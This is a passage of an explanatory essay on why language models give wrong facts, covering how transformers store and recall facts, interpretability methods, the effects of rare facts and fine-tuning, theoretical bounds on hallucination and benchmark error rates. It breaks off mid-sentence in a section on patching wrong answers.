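# Why language models give wrong facts about a subject when the fact is missing or mixed up with another

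## How does a language model store and recall a fact about a subject?

A language model learns from a very large amount of text to predict how a piece of writing continues, and it picks up facts in the process. When a model without a search engine names the capital of France, the answer comes from its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusted and then left fixed. Researchers call what a model can produce this way parametric knowledge. This knowledge has gaps, and the model often answers anyway, as fluently as when it is correct. The resulting false statements are usually called "hallucinations", though the word covers several different kinds of failure.

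A model given the words "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" may continue with "Portland", and one given "Barack Obama was born in the city of" may continue with "Chicago". *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses this pair to illustrate two sources of error. The errors look alike because each answer is a real American city, which is the right type of answer, and neither comes with any sign of doubt.

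Brenda Johnston is obscure, so the model's parameters hold almost nothing about her, and "Portland" is just a city that could follow those words. The parameters do hold a great deal about Obama. He lived and worked in Chicago for years, so his name and the city's appear together very often in the training text, and the model has learned that connection even though the connection doesn't answer the question.

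Researchers usually split a fact into three parts. In "Paris is the capital of France", Paris is the subject, "capital of" is the relation and France is the object. The answer "Portland" is a missing-fact error, which is a wrong answer a model gives when its parameters hold no usable fact to answer the question about the subject. The answer "Chicago" is a mixed-fact error, which is a wrong answer assembled from facts the model holds but that belong to another relation, subject or condition. Here the relation is wrong, because Obama worked in Chicago but was born in Honolulu. The two definitions can overlap. If a model had learned about Obama's career in Chicago but not his birth in Honolulu, the answer "Chicago" would fit both, because the model lacks the fact in question and gives a related one instead.

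We have to trace the computation inside the model to tell which kind of error it made, because the wording of its answer isn't enough.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for showing non-experts what happens inside such a model. A transformer then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 48 layers.

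A layer makes two additions to each vector. One comes from attention, the only part of the machine that moves information from one token's position to another's. Attention consists of many heads working side by side; each head computes a set of weights over the positions it has access to, takes a weighted mixture of the vectors there, and adds a transformed version of that mixture to the vector at its own position. The other addition comes from the MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer), which works on one position at a time. A common reading treats the MLP as a lookup table: a pattern in the incoming vector acts as a key, and the layer adds whatever content training has attached to that key. In short:

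new vector = old vector + attention's addition + MLP's addition

The running total at each position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 for GPT-2) and turns the scores into probabilities. It picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. The probabilities add up to one, so some token is always the most likely, even if the parameters hold nothing about the subject.

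One restriction matters a lot for recall. Attention can draw on the current position and earlier ones, never on later ones. In "Beats Music is owned by", the vector at "Music" is therefore exactly the same as it would be in "Beats Music was founded in". When the model processes the name, the question does not yet exist for it, and anything about the company that might turn out to be useful has to go into the vector regardless. (Word order can change this. In "What instrument did Elvis Presley play?" the word "instrument" comes before the name, so the vectors at the name can draw on it.)

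Because of the same restriction, a model has access to a whole name only at the name's last token. For example, GPT-style models split the name of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea", so they have access to all of it only at "nea".

### From the subject to the answer

The correct continuation of "Beats Music is owned by" is "Apple". In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) worked out how two open models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, produce such answers. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers.

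During subject enrichment, MLP sublayers in the lower and middle layers add attributes of the company to the residual stream at the position of "Music". Meanwhile, information from the words "is owned by" moves to the final position, where the answer has to appear, so the vector there comes to represent roughly that an owner is needed. Then, during answer extraction, attention heads at the final position in the upper layers read the enriched vector at "Music" and copy over the attribute that fits, which is "Apple".

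It is a tidy story, and how far to believe it depends on the instruments behind it.

Evidence for enrichment comes mainly from the logit lens. This method takes the conversion from vectors to token scores, which the model normally performs only after the last layer, and applies it at earlier layers to see which tokens a vector is closest to. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the prompt is about the Eiffel Tower, and the layer-20 vector at the word "Tower" gives "France" first and "Paris" third. Geva and colleagues found similar results on a larger scale. At "Iron Man", GPT-2's layer 40 gives "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark".

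The researchers measured this by taking the top 50 tokens at each layer and counting how many also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words. At the subject's last token, the share rises through the layers to nearly 50%. Averaging the raw token vectors before the first layer gives only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J. Zeroing the MLP additions across ten consecutive early layers of GPT-2 cut the share by about 88%, while zeroing the attention additions instead cut it by less than 30%. In these models, at least, the MLP layers add most of the information about the subject.

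They add loose associations, though, rather than a list of facts. GPT-2's top tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The measure counts words associated with the subject, and some of these would be wrong answers to almost any question about it.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens fails to give sensible readings for several model families. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, two other open models, the top token in more than half the layers is often the input token. The lens is also consistently biased towards certain tokens. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the gap between the lens's average output and the model's actual average output is around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, compared with 0.0068 bits between a small and a large Pythia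 model. Their remedy, the tuned lens, applies a learned correction to each layer before converting its state to token predictions. No lens's readings alone can establish that the model uses the information they show. A token that ranks first at layer 10 may be gone by layer 30, and information that later layers depend on may never appear as a top token.

### Breaking the machine on purpose

To trace how information moves through a model, Geva and colleagues blocked attention between parts of the prompt, a method they call attention knockout. With "Beats Music is owned by", for example, they would stop the final position from drawing on "Beats Music" in a band of neighbouring layers and check whether the probability of "Apple" drops. Over about 1,200 prompts per model, blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the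 other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. This difference in layers is evidence that the relation reaches the final position before the subject's attributes do.

Blocking a route between positions shows that the route matters at a given depth, but not what information travelled along it. Information can also bypass the block if it crossed between the positions in an earlier layer, so the experiment blocks nine layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J.

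To study the last step, the researchers applied the lens again, this time to attention's additions at the final position. In 68.2% of GPT-2's correct answers, at least one layer's attention addition had the eventual answer as its top token (an extraction event), compared with 31.3% for MLP additions. The attention heads also selected the answer, raising it from an average vocabulary rank of about 1,000 in the subject's own vector to first place. When the researchers substituted subject vectors from early layers, before much enrichment had happened, extraction events became up to 50% rarer. In almost a third of correct answers, no attention layer ranked the answer first, so the three steps describe the usual route but probably not the only one.

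Not all facts are stored in the MLP layers for attention to retrieve. In 30.2% of GPT-2's extraction events and 39.3% of GPT-J's, the weights of some attention head already linked the subject's tokens to the answer.

Activation patching, the other main way of interfering, copies a vector from one run of the model into another to see whether the answer changes. The model normally completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". Lincroft and colleagues took the layer-20 vector at "Tower" from the Eiffel Tower prompt, put it into the Colosseum prompt at the same layer, and got "Paris". The lens had decoded this same vector as "France" first and "Paris" third. Probably the vector carried both the country and the city, and the words "in the city of" determined which one the model gave.

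Causal tracing, an earlier version of the technique, started much of this research. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) ran GPT-2 three times on each of 1,000 factual prompts, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the correct next word is "Seattle". The first run was normal. In the second, they added enough random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens to spoil the answer. In the third, they kept the noise but restored a single vector, at one position and one layer, to its normal value. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector at the subject's last token, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only an MLP addition at that position recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring only an attention addition recovered up to 1.6.

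So a great deal of the information about the Space Needle passes through one spot in the middle of the network. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the most useful guidance on what such a result shows. Restoring a good vector in a spoiled run tests whether that vector is enough to bring the answer back, while putting a bad vector into a good run tests whether the answer needs the original. The two tests can give different results. If two heads can each supply "Rome" independently, spoiling either one leaves the answer unchanged, although both take part. Real models contain backup heads that become active when another head fails. In one study they compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so a head can look much less important than it is.

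A patching result also depends on the choice of prompts, because patching finds only the parts of the model that handle the difference between them. Swapping "Colosseum" for "Louvre" finds the parts that deal with the landmark, while swapping "in the city of" for "in the country of" finds the parts that choose which attribute to give. Patching misses parts that do the same work in both prompts. The noise in causal tracing is another weakness, because the model can sometimes recover the right answer unaided when the noise level is slightly lower. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reported that finding where a fact has its effect doesn't reveal which layer to change to overwrite it.

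### Reading vectors with a second model

Two further methods involve training a separate model on the language model's vectors. In the simpler one, the linear probe, a researcher might collect the vectors at the last token of two thousand names, half of musicians and half of athletes, label each vector by profession, and fit a straight boundary between the two groups. If the boundary sorts new names correctly, the vectors contain information about profession in an easily readable form.

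Finding information with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it. Belrose and colleagues point out that probes can rely on features that have no bearing on the model's own performance. Course notes from the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, add that a probe needs a fixed set of labels in advance, so it can only find what somebody thought to look for. For example, a probe trained to tell correct answers from false ones might succeed by telling famous people from obscure ones.

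A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train, without labels, to rewrite each vector as accurately as possible as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of many thousands. They then read the texts on which a direction is most active and name it. If a direction is active on Chopin, Busoni and Clara Schumann and hardly anywhere else, "pianist" is a reasonable guess at what it represents.

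The meaning assigned to a direction remains a guess, because the direction may respond to something else that the reader hasn't noticed. The dictionary also varies with the training settings, and a vector rewritten with it never quite matches the original. A direction's activity alone doesn't prove that the answer depends on it, but researchers can test this by changing the activity and checking whether the answer changes. Heimersheim and Nanda include these directions among the things that can be patched.

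### Which models, and which answers

The early experiments on recall used GPT-style models, but not all transformers recall facts the same way. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the main experiments on 17 models and gave detailed results for four small ones, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters each. In GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B, the early MLP layers mattered, as in the earlier experiments. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on it, restoring early attention layers had a larger effect than restoring early MLP layers, and most of that effect came from a single layer.

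However, when the researchers corrupted those attention layers instead of restoring them, the effect on the answer barely changed, which is odd if the layers are so important. They concluded that the test had failed to suppress attention properly, so they zeroed the layers' additions instead and again found that attention mattered more. They are probably right, but their conclusion rests on 100 sentences per model and on a third test to settle a disagreement between the first two. For now, the broad sequence of enrichment and extraction seems more certain than any claim about which component does the enriching.

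Geva and colleagues analysed only prompts that the model completed correctly, and assumed that the model had recalled the fact each time. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025) questioned that assumption. A model that continues "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have stored the fact, or it may only have linked a Swedish-sounding name to Sweden. The researchers examined the 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 gets right in the standard test set, and judged that 510 of the answers probably relied on such shortcuts. For 365, the subject was so little known that the model was unlikely to have memorised the fact.

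They then built cleaner sets of examples for GPT-2 and for two Llama 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. When the model had probably memorised the fact, the middle MLP layers mattered, much as in the earlier work. When it was guessing or using a shortcut, the critical computation happened late, in MLP layers at the final position. The earlier finding therefore still holds for real recall, but it was based partly on correct answers that the model had reached without recalling the fact.

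It also covered only correct answers, such as "Honolulu", and left out wrong ones, such as "Chicago". It was still unclear whether the findings carried over to errors when Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) took up the question in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*. A year later, Cheang and colleagues still described the internal processes behind hallucinations as less well understood than those behind correct answers.

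## Why are some facts missing from a model's parameters?

A model's parameters may hold no usable trace of Brenda Johnston's birthplace even if a web page in the training text stated it. Chang and colleagues found in 2024 that each encounter with a fact slightly raises the probability of the right answer, and that this gain then fades while the model trains on other text. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues saw a similar pattern in small models, with even more forgetting. If a fact keeps reappearing, the gains build up faster than they fade, but if it appears only once or twice, they may be gone by the end of training. Repetition therefore improves the odds that a model retains a fact, but there is probably no fixed number of appearances that guarantees it.

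### Counting the documents

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many documents in the training text of several open models mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of questions right when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

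The count is crude because a page can mention Dante and Florence without saying he was born there. The researchers read one document for each of 300 questions and judged that 33% contained enough information to answer the question. At that rate, a count of ten documents includes roughly three that state the fact.

People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions about rare facts, which is evidence against the explanation that models do badly on these questions simply because they are harder. A retraining experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of English web pages. They then trained another after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the collection. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents.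 Deletion made little difference on questions that had originally had few, because the first model already did badly on them.

Outsiders can't count the documents about a subject when a company keeps its training text secret. In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), Mallen and colleagues used the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views as a stand-in. Their test, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions covering 16 relations, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model than GPT-2, answered 35% correctly overall but only 19% of the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects. A much smaller open model, with 6 billion parameters, answered about 15% of those correctly, so GPT-3's extra size helped very little on them.

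Even these low scores include some correct guesses. A model can often guess a country from the sound of a name, and "red" is a reasonable guess for the colour of something. Accuracy on country questions was high and showed no trend with popularity, whereas accuracy on film director questions rose steadily with popularity.

Both studies are now dated. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from the BLOOM models that a model would need roughly a quadrillion parameters to do well on questions about rare facts, which now looks too pessimistic. But *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), still describes failures on rare knowledge as persistent.

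### What the largest models hold now

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) presents the main challenge to the idea that rare facts are missing. The researchers tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in two ways. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the fact appears and asked for the missing piece. To find out whether the model could use the fact, they asked four questions without the article, two in each direction (for example, where Oasis played their first gig, and which band played its first gig at that club).

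GPT-5 and Gemini 3 passed the storage test on 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to answer directly on between a quarter and a third of them. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of the pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Among the facts it had stored, it could recall 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones without reasoning first. They conclude that rare facts are mostly in the parameters of such models and that the difficulty is in recalling them.

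I think that conclusion needs some trimming, or at least the numbers allow another reading.

A model passed the storage test if it succeeded on either of two versions, but had to succeed on all four questions to pass the other test, so some of the gap comes from the stricter standard. The storage scores are also so close to 100% that a large difference between popular and rare facts looks small. Gemini 3 Pro was missing 0.5% of the popular facts and 5.5% of the rare ones, so a rare fact was eleven times as likely to be missing. Among stored facts, a rare one was only about 2.4 times as likely as a popular one to be inaccessible.

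Brenda Johnston presumably lacks a Wikipedia article, which even the subjects in the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia have. Missing facts are also much more common in smaller models. The 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, had failed to store 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version. Researchers who trace recall inside models mostly use models in that size range.

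### Room for facts

A model with too few parameters can't hold every fact, however often they appear in its training data. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li estimated the limit at 2 bits per parameter by training models on controlled sets of facts and calculating how much information the models had kept. A birthday is one date out of 365, which takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits, so four or five parameters could in principle store one (leaving aside what it takes to recognise the person). A model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which by their estimate is more than the content of English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

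Later estimates vary. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Morris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. The paper also cites a 2024 estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, a public database, would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Capacity also depends on how long the model trains and how much of its text is junk. Allen-Zhu and Li found that putting the source website's name in front of each document raised capacity significantly, apparently because the model learned which sites were rich in facts.

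Two bits per parameter is therefore an upper limit that a model reaches under good conditions. Real training text repeats some facts many times and others hardly at all, so a model can lack a rare fact even when it has plenty of capacity to store it.

Variety of wording matters as well as repetition. A model trained on only one wording of a biography may learn to reproduce it without being able to answer a question about the person. In experiments with invented biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li found in 2023 that models needed varied text to acquire usable knowledge. Zucchet and colleagues confirmed that shuffling sentence order was crucial and that some variety in phrasing helped.

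### The order in which a model learns

Zucchet and colleagues tracked a small model with 44 million parameters as it trained on such biographies. Each invented person had a unique name and six attributes, including a birthplace drawn from 800 cities. They tested the model on sentences about each person that it had never seen, so it couldn't succeed by reciting its training text.

The model first learned which answers were possible and how common they were. At that stage, it could do no better for any birthplace than spread its probability over the 800 cities. It then stopped improving for a period almost proportional to the number of people in the data. The model began to connect particular people with their attributes only after this plateau.

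During the plateau, the model was building the attention routes that later carry an attribute from the name to the answer. To test this, the researchers retrained the model from scratch using attention patterns from a copy that had already passed the plateau, and the plateau disappeared. Without those routes, when the model predicts a wrong birthplace, the training signal spreads over irrelevant words and barely changes what the model computes at the name.

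Before the model began to learn about the people in its training data, it spread its guesses about unfamiliar people across all the possible answers, as it should with no information. Once it began to learn, it also began to make confident, wrong predictions about people it had never seen. It was still less confident about them than about people it had learned about, so its confidence partly distinguished unfamiliar people from familiar ones.

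When a few people appeared much more often than the rest, the plateau was shorter, but the model then learned more slowly about the others. Training on a small group first and everyone afterwards worked better than using either an even or an uneven mix throughout. These were tiny models trained only on biographies, and it is uncertain how closely large models follow the same stages.

### Facts that appear exactly once

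*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that some errors of this kind may be unavoidable in a base model that fits its training text well. A base model has learned to predict text but has not yet had the further training that turns it into an assistant.

Kalai and colleagues begin with a simpler task, judging whether a given statement is true. Any language model can do this crudely, because it assigns a probability to every statement, and statements above some threshold can be counted as true and the rest as false. They prove that the rate at which a model generates errors is roughly at least twice the rate at which it misjudges statements. If a person's birthday never appeared in training, there is no way to tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones.

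An idea of Alan Turing's can be used to estimate how often a model will face such a person. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she has recorded only once. The chance that her next bird is of a new species is then about 20 in 100. In the same way, the share of training statements whose fact appears only once (the singleton rate) estimates how much the training text left out.

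For arbitrary facts, the theorem holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question, and N is the number of training examples. The term δ measures one kind of miscalibration, a mismatch between the probability the model gives to its more confident answers and how often those answers occur in the training text.

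Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. The singleton rate is 200/1,000, or 20%, so we should expect a base model to give a wrong birthday at least about 20% of the time, if people come up in the questions in the same proportions as in the training text. The errors come from people who never appeared in that text, so the estimate would stay the same even if the model memorised all 1,000 statements, including those 200.

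Strictly, the theorem guarantees no minimum error rate in this example, because the term with the square root is about 2.4 when N is 1,000, far more than the 0.2. With a million statements and the same singleton rate, the term shrinks to about 0.12 and the guaranteed error rate is nearly 8%, less δ. With a billion statements, the guaranteed rate is about 19%.

The 1,000 also has to be the number of statements. If it were the number of people, with 200 appearing once and the other 800 appearing ten times each, there would be 8,200 statements and a singleton rate of only 2.4%.

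The theorem also assumes that facts follow no pattern, as birthdays do, and that each has one correct answer that can be written in only one way. Birthplaces fit the first assumption less well, since a name like Astrid Lindgren's hints at where the person was born. The proof assumes error-free training text too, though Kalai and colleagues expect errors in the text to make matters worse.

The most important condition is calibration. A model could avoid every error by answering "I don't know" to everything, but its output would no longer resemble the training text and δ would be large. Ordinary training keeps δ small, because if making all the model's confident answers slightly more or less probable would reduce its loss, training would normally have made that change already. Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that all language models must hallucinate, because a system that used a database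 of answers and a calculator, and output "I don't know" for everything else, would never do so.

Other theorists have questioned how much such results establish. *Innovation* (2026) shows that an earlier version by Kalai and Vempala (2024) has an error term that, under its basic assumptions, grows with the amount of training text until the bound guarantees nothing. The paper offers an alternative that ties the rate of false statements to how much probability a model gives to any statement it hasn't seen, and doesn't depend on counting facts that appear once. Under this alternative, only a model that never goes beyond its training text is safe.

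*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) makes different assumptions. It builds on a framework by Kleinberg and Mullainathan in which an algorithm sees examples from an unknown language and has to produce valid strings. For any countable collection of languages, some algorithm makes only a finite number of errors. But that algorithm can choose which strings to produce, whereas a language model asked for Brenda Johnston's birthday can't switch to a person better covered in its training data.

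The results of Calderon and colleagues raise a more practical objection. If the largest models have stored most of the facts they get wrong, at least on Wikipedia subjects, a theorem about facts absent from training explains only part of their errors. The theorem can still be correct, because it sets only a minimum for errors, and failures to recall stored facts can add more.

### Rewards for guessing

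Kalai and colleagues also argue that errors survive the later stages of training, when developers try to reduce them, because most tests reward guessing. These tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right would score 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by declining to answer. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined use this scoring.

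They propose stating a confidence threshold in each question and penalising errors to match. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer would lose nine points, so guessing would raise a model's expected score only if it was more than 90% likely to be right. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it is less clear how much of the problem scoring explains, because they don't train models under the two scoring rules and compare them.

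### Teaching a model new facts afterwards

Developers can try to add a missing fact through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Gekhman and colleagues tested the effects of this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They sorted questions by whether PaLM 2-M, a Google model, could already answer them, then fine-tuned the model on sets of questions and answers with different proportions of new facts. The model learned the new facts significantly more slowly than facts consistent with its existing knowledge. As it learned the new facts, its tendency to give wrong answers to other questions rose linearly.

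Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026), in *MoRFI*, repeated the experiment on three open models and examined their internals. They trained each model for up to 50 passes on seven equal-sized sets of facts, of which 0% to 100% were unknown to the model. Accuracy on separate test questions fell as the share of unknown facts rose, and longer training made the drop larger. Llama 3.1 8B scored 33.3% after fine-tuning on known facts alone and 17.8% in its worst version, trained only on unknown facts. The corresponding figures were 36.0% and 19.1% for Gemma 2 9B, and 31.9% and 15.7% for Mistral 7B.

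The researchers then used sparse autoencoders to find directions in each model's middle layer whose activity rose or fell steadily as the share of unknown facts increased. They strengthened or weakened these directions one at a time in the damaged models. The best single change raised Llama's accuracy from 17.8% to 23.8%, Mistral's from 15.7% to 21.9% and Gemma's from 19.1% to 22.7%. Changing directions that had shown no trend mostly didn't help or lowered accuracy.

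The model fine-tuned on known facts also got between 72% and 87% of the answers recovered by the leading directions right. So at least some of the lost facts were probably still in the parameters, and fine-tuning had kept the model from retrieving them. However, many of the gains came on questions about countries and capitals, and results on PopQA had shown that country questions are easy to guess, so some of the improvement could be better guessing. The best changes also pushed the directions well past their levels in the undamaged model, and Dimakopoulos and colleagues don't claim to have found the mechanism of forgetting.

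Zucchet and colleagues found damage closer to overwriting. When they fine-tuned their small model on new people, its knowledge of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The attention patterns hardly changed, and a tiny network with no attention lost its knowledge the same way, so they attribute most of the damage to the MLP layers, where new associations corrupt old ones. Mixing old biographies into the new data reduced the final loss but didn't prevent the initial drop. Both kinds of damage may occur together, since the best single change in each of the three larger models restored only about 20% to 40% of the lost accuracy.

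Fine-tuning a model on a new fact can also make the words of the answer more probable even in unrelated contexts, according to evidence reviewed in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025).

### How often current models are wrong

A score on a fact test depends on both how many questions a model can answer correctly and what it does when it can't. AA-Omniscience, a test of about 6,000 questions from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2025), measures the two separately. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly instead of declining. The overall index adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and runs from −100 to 100.

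When the test came out in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis's list with 44. The test has since been updated to version 1.1, so scores from different months may not be strictly comparable.

Subtracting the index from the accuracy gives the percentage of wrong answers, and the other figures can be worked out from that. The figures below come from the lists that Artificial Analysis published in April, August and September 2026. They are approximate because the published scores are rounded.

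| Model | List | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 5 | August | 61% | 24% | 15% | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5 | August | 65% | 22% | 13% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |

Storing more facts doesn't necessarily make a model better at declining questions it can't answer. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the April list, yet it declined hardly any of the questions it couldn't answer. Claude Fable 5.1 got about two more questions in every hundred right than Claude Fable 5, but also about two more wrong. MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had a hallucination rate of only 1% on the September list. A model can achieve that rate by declining almost every question it would get wrong, however few facts it holds.

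## Where does recall fail when the answer is wrong?

When a model answers wrongly, recall could have failed during enrichment at the subject's name or during extraction at the end of the prompt.

Two studies of wrong answers seem to conflict. Yu and colleagues looked for the step at which the right answer gets lost. In Llama-2, 78% of the errors they studied seemed to happen late, after the right answer had already appeared inside the model. Cheang and colleagues later examined whether wrong answers depended on the subject. In Llama-3, 84% of the errors they studied barely did, as if the model had recalled nothing about the subject.

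### Following the right answer

Yu and colleagues took about 80,000 unfinished sentences from ParaRel, a public collection of facts with several wordings for each. A typical one is "The headquarter of Strait Shipping is located in", which should continue with "Wellington". The sentences cover 12 relations, such as a person's native language, a product's manufacturer and the continent a place is on. The queries listed for these relations total 9,543, so the 80,000 sentences probably express about 9,500 facts in about eight wordings each.

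They tested three open models: the chat version of Llama-2 (7 billion parameters), Pythia (6.9 billion) and GPT-J (6 billion). They treated a model's most likely capitalised token as its answer, and counted it as correct if the true answer started with that token. If none of the model's 50 most likely tokens had a capital letter, they dropped the sentence for that model, so the three sets of results cover different sentences.

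For each error, they applied the logit lens to each MLP layer's output at the last token of the subject's name and recorded the true answer's best rank across layers. If the true answer never reached the top 1% of the vocabulary (rank 320 or better for Llama-2, 502 or better for the other two models), they called the error an enrichment hallucination. Otherwise, they assumed that enrichment had worked and called the error an extraction hallucination.

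For example, Llama-2 continued "Asprey's headquarters are in" with "New", presumably the start of "New York". The right answer, "London", never reached the top 1% at the company's name, so this is an enrichment error. The model also continued "Darrell Nulisch originates from" with "Chicago" instead of "Dallas". "Dallas" had reached the top 1% at his name, so this is an extraction error.

| | Llama-2 | Pythia | GPT-J |
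|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences kept | 50,682 | 41,387 | 32,477 |
| Answered correctly | 49.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Enrichment errors, as a share of all errors | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Extraction errors, as a share of all errors | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

When the models answered correctly, the true answer had reached the top 1% in the vast majority of cases, so the cutoff is related to recall. Yu and colleagues also found that the MLP layers add much less of the true answer in enrichment errors than in extraction errors, but this mostly follows from how they defined the two classes. They then measured how strongly attention at the final position favoured the true answer over the 100 tokens that the MLP layers had promoted most at the name. Attention did this poorly in both kinds of error, as we might expect whenever the answer is wrong.

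### How much depends on the cutoff

The true answer needs only one good layer out of 32 to pass this test. If a word's rank in each layer were random, it would have a 1% chance per layer, and its chance of passing at least once would be

1 − 0.99³² ≈ 27.5%

For GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the figure is about 24.5%. This is a rough baseline, since the layers aren't independent and the answers aren't random words. If errors without any real enrichment pass the test at these rates, the share of extraction errors falls from 78% to about 70% for Llama-2, from 70% to about 58% for Pythia, and from 33% to about 11% for GPT-J.

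The true baseline could well be higher, because many of the relations have only a few likely answers, such as the continents. Loose associations can also pass the test. "Thailand" appears at Sukarno's name, so if a question about him had "Thailand" as its answer, the test would count it as retrieved. Some answers are also part of the subject's name. "Honda RA272 is produced by" should continue with "Honda", but finding "Honda" at that name is little evidence of a stored fact.

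The test can also miss facts that the model has retrieved. The logit lens has the bias that Belrose and colleagues measured, and *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) warns that its top-ranked tokens are hard to trust in early layers, where enrichment begins. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the lens is only approximate, especially in early layers, and recommend the tuned lens for future work. The test also covers only what the MLP layers add, although Geva and colleagues found some facts in the weights of attention heads.

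It would be fairer to compare the true answer with other answers of the same type, which is part of the method in *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026). That paper separates two questions: whether the right answer's first token can be decoded partway through the network, and whether the model ranks it first at the end. To decode it, the researchers use the logit lens, a tuned version that corrects for the lens's bias, and a probe trained to tell right answers from decoys that fit the same relation. They compare this probe with one trained on randomised labels, to check that its success doesn't come merely from the training. What the model finally produces depends on a margin:

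margin = support for the right answer − support for its strongest competitor

On this account, even when the right answer is easy to decode in the middle layers, the model can still give another answer because it has more support. The attention heads could produce an extraction error even while working normally.

GPT-J's results are another reason for caution. Its share of enrichment errors was more than twice Pythia's, which Yu and colleagues suggest is because GPT-J lacks general knowledge. But GPT-J answered slightly more of its sentences correctly, 26.6% against Pythia's 24.8%. It also had more sentences dropped, and if we count correct answers out of all 80,000 sentences, GPT-J scores about 11% and Pythia about 13%. Neither gap in knowledge is large enough to explain such different shares of enrichment errors. Part of the difference may come from the lens, which works better on some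 model families than on others.

### Patching a wrong answer

Yu and colleagues also tested their classes by adapting causal tracing. Meng and colleagues had used noise to spoil right answers. Here the answers were already wrong, so the researchers looked for noise that made them less wrong. Their measure was

y = ln (probability of the wrong answer ÷ probability of the right answer)

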